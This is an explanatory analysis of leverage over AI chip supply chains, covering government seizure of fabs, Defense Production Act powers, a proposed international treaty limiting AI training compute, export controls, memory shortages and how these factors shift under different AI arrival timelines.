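Even a government that controls a chip plant may be unable to make chips in it. Nexperia's products are simple enough for its Chinese unit to replace its wafers within about a year, but an advanced fab depends on far more outside help. Toolmakers station engineers there, supply spare parts and update the machines' software. If the toolmakers disapproved of a takeover, their engineers could leave, as American engineers left Chinese fabs in 2022.

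Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the company's fabs inoperable, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu had an interest in discouraging an invasion, but he described the suppliers' role accurately.

Another obstacle is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Making an advanced chip takes roughly a thousand steps. If each step has the same chance $p$ of leaving a chip undamaged, the yield is

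$$p^{1000}$$

The yield is about 90 percent when $p$ is 99.99 percent, but about 37 percent when $p$ is 99.9 percent. These figures are invented, and real steps differ in difficulty, but the example shows how slightly less care at every step could ruin most of a fab's output.

Engineers keep yields high partly through tacit knowledge, which is skill gained by practice that they can't fully write down. Intel copes with this by copying a successful fab in every detail, even features with no obvious effect on the chips. TSMC had trouble transferring its knowledge even to its own plant. In 2023 it delayed its first Arizona fab, blamed a shortage of skilled workers, and sent technicians from Taiwan to help. A hostile government would have to get this knowledge from engineers who might not want to share it. It could punish sabotage, but it would struggle to tell deliberate carelessness from an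 ordinary drop in yields.

These obstacles are much smaller if the staff and suppliers cooperate. During the Second World War the US government seized dozens of plants, mostly over labour disputes, and generally left the existing managers to run them. If the South Korean government took over SK Hynix in a war, it might likewise keep nearly everyone at work.

### What the Defense Production Act can order

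The main American law for directing private production is the Defense Production Act of 1950, most of whose powers Congress has to renew periodically. It gives the president several powers short of a takeover:

- Priority. The government can require a firm to accept an order that it judges necessary for national defence, and to fill that order before its other customers' orders.
- Allocation. The government can direct scarce materials, services or facilities to particular uses.
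- Finance. It can lend money or promise purchases to expand production.
- Information. It can make companies answer questions about their industry. In 2023 President Biden used this power to make AI developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A priority order changes who gets a product without creating more of it. Suppose Micron can make 100 stacks of HBM a day and has promised them all to cloud companies. An order for 30 stacks for a government laboratory leaves the cloud companies with 70. The law protects Micron from damages claims over the 30 they don't receive.

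Under the Commerce Department's rules, a firm can refuse an order for a product it doesn't normally make, or from a buyer who won't pay its regular price. If it can't meet the delivery date, it has to offer the earliest date it can meet. American officials also can't use the act to direct fabs in South Korea, where Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM. So in a memory shortage they could require Micron to fill their orders first, but Micron is the smallest of the three HBM makers.

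The Defense Production Act originally let the president requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. In 1952, without relying on the act, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to seize them. A separate law, the Military Selective Service Act, still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses certain orders for the armed forces, but it would be poorly suited to a dispute over commercial AI.

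### Why stopping production is easier

A fab needs machines, chemicals, staff and electricity, and losing any one of them can stop it. Officials can halt a fab by cutting the power or forbidding shipments, without knowing how to make a chip, and can see from outside whether it has stopped. In the Nexperia dispute, China blocked exports within days, but a Dutch court and two governments have not restored the company's supply chain, even after a year of talks.

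A halt by one government lasts only until buyers find substitutes. Honda switched to other components, and Nexperia's Chinese unit switched to other wafers. Buyers of accelerators would find this much harder, since TSMC makes nearly all of them. A Taiwanese order to close the island's fabs would stop most of the world's production, but it would also devastate Taiwan's economy and anger the United States, which Taiwan relies on for weapons. This is why serious proposals to slow AI through the supply chain involve many governments acting together.

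### An international agreement to limit AI chips

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe an agreement that would work roughly as follows:

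1. The United States and China lead a coalition and run its executive council. They recruit other countries with security guarantees and access to permitted AI, and put sanctions on those that refuse.
2. Intelligence agencies and police find the existing AI chips. Anyone with computing power above that of 16 H100s, an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022, has to move the chips to a monitored facility.
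3. Inspectors track new chips from the fab onwards and check how owners use them.
4. The coalition bans any training run that takes more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations, and requires approval for runs above $10^{22}$.
5. It also bans research that would lead towards superintelligence or make cheating easier, because better algorithms would otherwise allow stronger models on the same chips.

Under the plan, chipmakers could continue production as long as every accelerator went to a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten, whose analysis builds on it, would halt output at any fab that inspectors couldn't track.

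Scher and colleagues think the United States and China both have to join. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They would consider adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the council, which presumably means states like Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Those governments would have to let inspectors into the fabs whether or not they joined the council.

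Chips that already exist are the hardest part. Suppose one H100 sustains $5 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second during training, about half its theoretical maximum at a common level of precision. The time a cluster needs is the size of the training run divided by the cluster's combined speed:

| Size of cluster | Time for $10^{22}$ operations | Time for $10^{24}$ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 14 days | 4 years |
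| 10,000 H100s | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |

The first row shows why the proposed limit on unmonitored chips is so low. The second row describes a data centre using about 10 megawatts, which is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A slightly smaller hidden site could exceed the training limit in under a week.

Finding such sites would be difficult. Epoch AI, a research group whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could find many more.

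People could still use today's AI under the agreement. For example, DeepSeek's R1 model took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Its developer couldn't legally train another like it from scratch, but users could keep running R1 on monitored chips.

Inspectors would have to distinguish this permitted use from forbidden training. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest limiting how much data can pass between groups of chips. Sending text to users requires little data transfer, whereas chips training a model together have to exchange far more data. Inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately, but most of the other methods need years of development.

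Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. The United States would have to give up its lead in AI while it is still trying to keep its best chips out of China.

### Whether one firm could force a slowdown by refusing to sell

A company that controls a scarce input could try to slow AI without waiting for a treaty. No supplier of chips, memory or chipmaking machines is known to have refused sales for this purpose. Nvidia stopped shipping Hopper chips to China but kept selling elsewhere, so its halt is not an example.

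SK Hynix had half the HBM market by revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If it stopped selling HBM, and memory were the only limit on production, the number of new accelerators would fall by about half. But buyers could switch to the 8-layer stacks that some already plan to use, and the remaining chips would then be enough for 50 percent more accelerators. Production would recover to 75 percent of its old level, with less memory in each accelerator, even before Samsung or Micron added capacity. Both rivals would also earn record prices, which would give them a strong reason to expand.

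If Nvidia stopped selling, TSMC could give its production slots to AMD, Google and other designers, so the supply of accelerators might eventually recover. If ASML stopped delivering new EUV machines, its customers would still have their old ones, so ASML would also have to stop servicing those to reduce output soon. Acting alone, TSMC could do the most damage, because no rival could replace its advanced production for years.

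Shareholders would probably intervene before the effects were large. SK Hynix would be giving up enormous profits, and customers with long-term contracts could sue. The company could recover some of the loss by making ordinary DRAM from the same wafers, but investors would still ask why it was turning away its most profitable business. They could vote out the directors, or press them to change course as Nvidia's investors did over Huang's resignation.

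The firm's home government could respond in several ways. American officials could give priority to orders from buyers a US company had refused, if they could connect those orders to national defence. EU competition law can treat a dominant company's refusal to supply as an abuse, which would be a risk for ASML. The Dutch court suspended Zhang at the request of his fellow directors, and directors who thought a chief executive was wrecking their company to slow AI could also try this.

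A firm's refusal would be harder to overcome if its engineers supported it, because a new chief executive couldn't replace their skills. A government that agreed with the firm's aims could also protect it from lawsuits and hostile shareholders. That government would need to withstand pressure from every other government whose companies had lost their supply.

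## How the answer changes with the length of time considered

A firm that stops selling can hurt its customers only until they find another supplier or a government makes it sell again. It may not hurt them at all in the first few weeks, while they use up their stock. The same firm can therefore have a lot of leverage over one year and very little over ten, which is why the checklist in the second section includes the time period.

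### How long each response takes

Several processes run at the same time during a dispute over supply, and some take years longer than others.

| Process | Usual length |
|---|---|
| Buyers use up their stocks | Days to a few months |
| Officials issue, change or lift an order | Days to months |
| Legislators pass a new law | Months to years |
| Companies build fabs, or new rivals catch up | Two years to more than ten |
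| AI itself advances | Disputed: forecasts range from two years to more than ten |

Buyers often keep little stock. During the chip shortage of the early 2020s, Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, said American companies were holding about five days' supply. In October 2025, SK Hynix's managers described their own and their customers' DRAM stocks as extremely low, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*. Honda had to halt a plant within weeks of losing Nexperia's chips. An AI developer is better protected than a carmaker because the accelerators it already owns keep working.

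Legal orders can be almost as fast. The US Commerce Department's November rule on rented computing was due to take effect three days after its release, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). HeadTopics' *US tightens AI chip export rules* reported that data centres already serving Chinese companies got 90 days to obtain a licence. That gives them until mid-February 2027. Officials can also leave a rule unenforced, as they did with the Biden administration's worldwide chip export rule of January 2025, which the November rule cancelled, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

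Laws take longer. The Chip Security Act was moving through Congress in April 2026, when Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) discussed it. The bill had still not passed by early December, and if it passes, the Commerce Department will have to turn it into detailed requirements.

Adding factories takes even longer. A fab takes two to three years to build in Taiwan, and TSMC's first one in Arizona took more than four years from announcement to production. Some new memory capacity should arrive in 2027. SK Hynix plans to open its first clean room at Yongin that February, and Micron is building two facilities in Idaho that will open in 2027 at the earliest, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Once a building is finished, engineers must still install and adjust its machines before production can begin. Samsung expects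 to complete its next fab at Pyeongtaek in the first half of 2027 and to start mass production there in late 2028. A new \$13 billion SK Hynix plant should start up in 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

Even very high prices do little to increase supply in the meantime. Worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, but the quantity shipped grew by only about 4 percent in the quarter, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

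The speed of AI progress matters because leverage that arrives after the decisive period is of little use. In 2025, ICLE set out the range of forecasts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had suggested that "super powerful AI" could emerge by 2026 or 2027. Critics of export controls were more concerned with a future in which the important advances took ten years or more. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, added a few years to AI executives' forecasts to account for their incentives, and arrived at about 2030 or a little later.

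### When the memory shortage might end

Memory makers expect a long shortage, and SK Hynix has become more confident of it. In October 2025 it expected HBM to stay scarce through 2027 (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix*, 2025). A year later it expected demand for memory to exceed supply through 2030 (TechRadar, *RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026). The two forecasts cover different products, which may explain some of the three-year difference. Samsung said in July 2026 that shortages would probably last through 2028 (The Tribune, *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*).

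Several outside analysts see 2028 as the turning point. In *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, written for Counterpoint, Hwang (2026) expected new production to change the market that year. In *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, written for Gartner, Masters (2026) expected no material relief from new capacity before 2028 and DRAM supply to stay tight through 2030. TrendForce is more optimistic for buyers. It expects prices to stabilise in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, or to start falling in late 2027 if demand is weak (Tom's Hardware, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*).

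The sellers have an interest in forecasting a long shortage, because it encourages customers to sign contracts now. Jason Chen, who runs the computer maker Acer, has accused them of exaggerating the shortage to protect their margins. Investors have doubts too. SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 percent below their mid-year peak when it reported record profits in October (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). But TrendForce's forecast relies partly on weaker demand from data centres, and that demand could easily recover.

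Under all these forecasts, memory stays scarce for at least most of 2027. If they are right, memory makers will have unusual power over their customers for another one to four years. Their contracts may outlast that power. Micron has signed 26 long-term agreements, some running through 2031, under which customers have pledged \$32 billion.

### An invented cutoff

Suppose a manufacturer produces 100 units a month and has two months' supply of a component in stock when its supplier cuts it off. Production stays at 100 for two months and then falls to 40 rather than zero, because the manufacturer can get some of the component elsewhere. After month 30, new suppliers restore production to 100.

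The supplier loses 5 a month at first, because other customers buy most of what this one would have bought. After month 30 it loses 20 a month, because the new suppliers also compete for those customers. All these numbers are invented.

Between months 2 and 30 the buyer's total loss after $t$ months is

$$60 \times (t - 2)$$

After month 30 it stays at 1,680. The supplier's total loss is $5t$ until month 30 and $150 + 20(t - 30)$ after that.

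| End of month | Buyer's total loss | Supplier's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 240 | 30 |
| 24 | 1,320 | 120 |
| 48 | 1,680 | 510 |
| 72 | 1,680 | 990 |

One month after the cutoff, only the supplier has lost anything. After two years, the buyer has lost 11 times as much as the supplier. The supplier's losses overtake the buyer's in month 107, after almost nine years.

If a government orders the supplier to resume deliveries and supply returns to normal at the end of month 4, the buyer's loss stops at 120, because it produced only 40 in each of two months. A buyer with four months' stock would have lost nothing. The supplier has leverage from when the buyer's stocks run out until the buyer finds a substitute or a government compels supply, whichever comes first. That period is months 3 to 30 without the order, but only months 3 and 4 with it.

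A buyer that looks ahead may give in before its stocks run out. On the first day it faces a loss of 1,680, so it should accept any demand that costs less than that, provided it believes the supplier will hold out. By the end of month 24, giving in would avoid only 360 in further losses, so a demand costing 500 is no longer worth accepting. If the buyer expects the government to act in month 4, it should refuse from the start any demand costing more than 120.

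Such an order works only where the government has authority over the supplier's factory, and the Dutch court had none over Nexperia's plant in Dongguan. Where a government lacks that authority, the buyer has to wait for substitutes, unless its own government can put pressure on the government that has it.

### The argument that chip policy is either too late or too weak

Some critics argue that policies on where companies make chips will matter little whether AI advances quickly or slowly. If advanced AI arrives within two or three years, developers will build it with chips from existing fabs, and a fab subsidised today will open too late. If AI advances slowly, chips will end up wherever they are most profitable. Export bans make it more expensive to move chips but rarely stop the trade, and enforcing them takes more effort every year. Companies can also rent computing abroad. On this view,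 the countries that use AI well will gain the most, wherever the chips are.

Cheap electricity makes up for only part of a weak chip's disadvantage. A chip that does a quarter as much work per unit of electricity costs no more to power for the same work if electricity is a quarter of the price. But in AI, hardware costs more than electricity.

One objection from people who study export controls is that the argument covers only very early and very late forecasts of advanced AI. If advanced AI arrives between the two, in 2032, controls will have had time to work, and China may not have had time to build an equally good chip industry.

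Controls can also matter without stopping all trade. Russia still sells oil despite sanctions, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to accept about \$15 to \$20 a barrel less than Brent crude. If American companies had ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones, they could run ten times as many copies of an equally good model. Chips are also less interchangeable than oil, because a buyer can't reliably check whether a foreign government has secret access to a chip.

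The effects of controls also take different lengths of time to appear:

| What a government restricts | Delay before it affects AI systems |
|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | About one to two years |
| HBM and chip-design software | Probably somewhere in between |
| Chipmaking machines | About five to six years |

The first figure allows 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and 6 to 18 months to develop a model on them. The effect on running existing models comes sooner. The last figure is based on EUV machines, which China has been unable to buy since 2019. By 2023 the lack of them was clearly limiting SMIC, and AI developers would feel a shortage of SMIC's chips a year or two later.

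After hearing these replies, at least one critic accepted that export controls probably matter, partly because Chinese companies face more obstacles to renting computing power than he had assumed. But he still doubted that building fabs in the West would matter, and pointed out that a control that starts to help in 2030 is useless to anyone who expects advanced AI by then.

The bills now before Congress would probably affect Chinese AI developers at different times. The AI Overwatch Act could affect them within a year or two. A new ban on machine sales under the MATCH Act might not affect them until about 2032, although a ban on servicing machines already in China would work sooner.

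### Whether ASML could wait for the runner-up

Advanced AI could change how long a supplier can hold out. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?* (Davidson, 2025) considers whether the leading country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The essay is openly speculative, and the debate about it produced an argument about ASML.

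Suppose one company develops AGI six months before anyone else. Its AI could help ASML design much better EUV machines, and the two companies would have to agree on how to divide the profits. ASML has no rival, so it could refuse a poor offer, wait six months and deal with the runner-up instead.

In bargaining terms, the runner-up is ASML's outside option. If the runner-up would offer terms worth 80 (another invented figure) and each month of waiting cost ASML 5, the option would be worth

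$$80 - 6 \times 5 = 50$$

ASML should then refuse anything below 50 from the leader. If the lead were 16 months or longer, waiting would be worth nothing.

The main objection is that the leader might manage without ASML. Its AI could steal ASML's designs, or the company could buy ASML, hire away ASML's engineers, or pay ASML's suppliers enough to build rival machines within six months. Defenders reply that ASML already guards against hackers and that much of what it knows is in its engineers' heads. Its factories also contain equipment that suppliers took years to make. A rival would probably need many months even with excellent AI, which seems plausible for such a complex machine.

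The argument is weaker if the leader can sabotage the runner-up, because ASML would then have no runner-up to wait for. ASML would also need an export licence to supply a runner-up abroad. Dutch and American officials would be very unlikely to approve sales to a Chinese company, so ASML's option of supplying a runner-up mostly depends on there being a second company in the United States or an allied country.

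### What buyers are using instead

Substitution is further along for some inputs than for others. Sanjeev Rana of the brokerage CLSA said in June 2026 that he didn't expect the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC to compete directly with the Korean firms soon, because their chips perform less well and use more power. But he also said that Samsung and SK Hynix could meet only 60 percent of their customers' demand, which leaves the Chinese firms a chance to supply the rest (Lee 2026, *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*). For now this helps buyers of ordinary memory much more than buyers of HBM.

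Custom accelerators take roughly two years to design. They weaken Nvidia's position but do little to weaken that of its suppliers, since these chips still need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and, in most cases, TSMC's fabs.

Chinese companies have replaced some of Nvidia's accelerators with Huawei's, though making enough Huawei accelerators is harder. SMIC was producing 7-nanometre chips by July 2022 without EUV machines, but the technology writer Ben Thompson, whom ICLE quotes, expected it to get no further until a Chinese supplier develops EUV. That could take a long time. By 2025, the Chinese lithography company SMEE had worked on chip-printing machines for 23 years without producing even the older immersion type.

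Chinese AI developers apparently still use American chips when they can. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow into China. DePue based the claim, reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, on his own research. Even if it is true, the companies may not have broken the law, because they could have rented the chips abroad.

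Renting computing power has become a major substitute. Singh cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. That estimate appeared before the new US rule could have had any effect.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 H100s. A data centre also needs permission before it starts renting existing chips to them above that limit. The limit is still fairly generous, since 750 H100s, at the speed assumed in the previous section, could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek R1's in about four months. The limit counts linked data centres together, but a company might get more computing power by renting from several unconnected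 ones.

Smuggling is harder to measure. A former Megaspeed executive allegedly helped smuggle Nvidia chips into China. Tom's Hardware puts their value at \$7.5 billion. Megaspeed says it complies with US export law. After the new rule came out, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Some legitimate customers there now also have to wait for licences.

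The fastest substitutes are also the easiest for officials to take away. A Chinese company can rent computing power long before it could build a fab, but one rule can end the rental within months. A working Chinese fab is much harder to shut down, although it may still need parts and service from foreign toolmakers.

Better algorithms can substitute for chips, and customs controls can't stop them. Chatham House argues that efficiency gains such as DeepSeek's mean chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. DeepSeek showed that a company can do more with fewer chips than many people had assumed. But companies with more chips can use the same techniques, especially when a developer publishes them, so efficiency gains don't necessarily close the gap between those companies and ones with fewer chips.

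### Whether export controls speed up substitution

Critics think the controls create the competition they are meant to prevent, as Nvidia argued about Huawei. Thompson argues more broadly that the United States is encouraging rivals in an industry it dominates. The chip analyst Dylan Patel thinks China will win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". The investor Nat Friedman has suggested that scarcity may also push Chinese engineers to find more efficient methods.

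Supporters of the restrictions reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. Its government kept most of the H200s out in 2026 even after the United States approved their sale, which is hard to explain if American restrictions are the main reason for its policy. Chinese chipmakers also need machines to meet demand, and restrictions on those machines have kept SMIC's output far below its plans. On efficiency, ICLE points out that working around weak hardware takes engineers' time away from other work.

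The evidence supports both sides, but over different periods. Controls have reduced the number of good chips China can make and buy in the 2020s, and they have probably given its companies a stronger reason to become independent by the 2030s. The size of the second effect is very uncertain because nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without the controls.

Thompson would keep strict controls on chipmaking machines and drop those on finished chips. This makes sense for someone who expects advanced AI to take many years, because machine controls take effect slowly but are hard to evade. Someone who expects it by 2028 should care more about controls on finished chips, since a new machine control would take effect too late.

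Long-lasting controls could also weaken the protection Taiwan gets from being useful to both China and the United States. China has less reason to avoid a war that would destroy TSMC's fabs if its companies can't buy TSMC's best chips anyway, and it would have even less reason if its own fabs caught up. The United States would still depend on Taiwan.

### Who gains if advanced AI arrives early or late

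The forecasts of advanced AI can be treated as windows, and different parties have leverage in each.

| Arrival of advanced AI | Who is in a stronger position | Who is in a weaker position |
|---|---|---|
| By about 2028 | The US government, owners of existing chips, China as a supplier of minerals | Governments counting on new fabs |
| Early 2030s | Governments that control chipmaking machines | Chinese chipmakers, and memory makers if there is a glut |
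| After 2035 | Countries that have built their own supply | Today's chokepoint holders |

If advanced AI arrives by about 2028, developers will have to build it largely with existing chips and with fabs already operating or under construction. That benefits the US government most, because it can give orders within days to Nvidia and the American companies that own much of the world's AI computing power. China's controls on rare earths also work quickly, within weeks.

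Memory makers would be bargaining while their products were still scarce. But they have already contracted to sell much of their output, including over 75 percent of Micron's production for the 2027 financial year. They would have to break those contracts to withhold the chips. ASML would have less leverage than its monopoly suggests, because a machine it delivers in 2027 may print few chips before 2028.

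An early arrival might also leave suppliers' governments with little time to use their leverage. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that if AI comes to dominate the economy and statecraft, countries without leading models of their own will have very little economic or political leverage. South Korea and the Netherlands would then do better to bargain before that happens. ASML's option to wait is an exception, but only while two companies are competing and neither can replace ASML.

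In the early 2030s, control of chipmaking machines should matter more. Restrictions from the mid-2020s will have had their full effect on Chinese fabs, and China may still lack EUV machines of its own. Memory makers could be much weaker by then. If the new fabs cause a glut of memory chips, memory makers and the governments that could block their sales will lose leverage, as in the bargaining example in the second section.

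If advanced AI arrives after 2035, most of today's shortages will probably be over. China will have had a decade or more to improve its chips and machines, and American export controls will have lost much of their force unless EUV proves exceptionally hard to copy. The subsidised fabs that come too late under the early forecast will be in full production. China's hold on rare earths and gallium will probably weaken too, because other countries will have had time to build refineries, provided they keep paying for them after Chinese supplies become cheap again.
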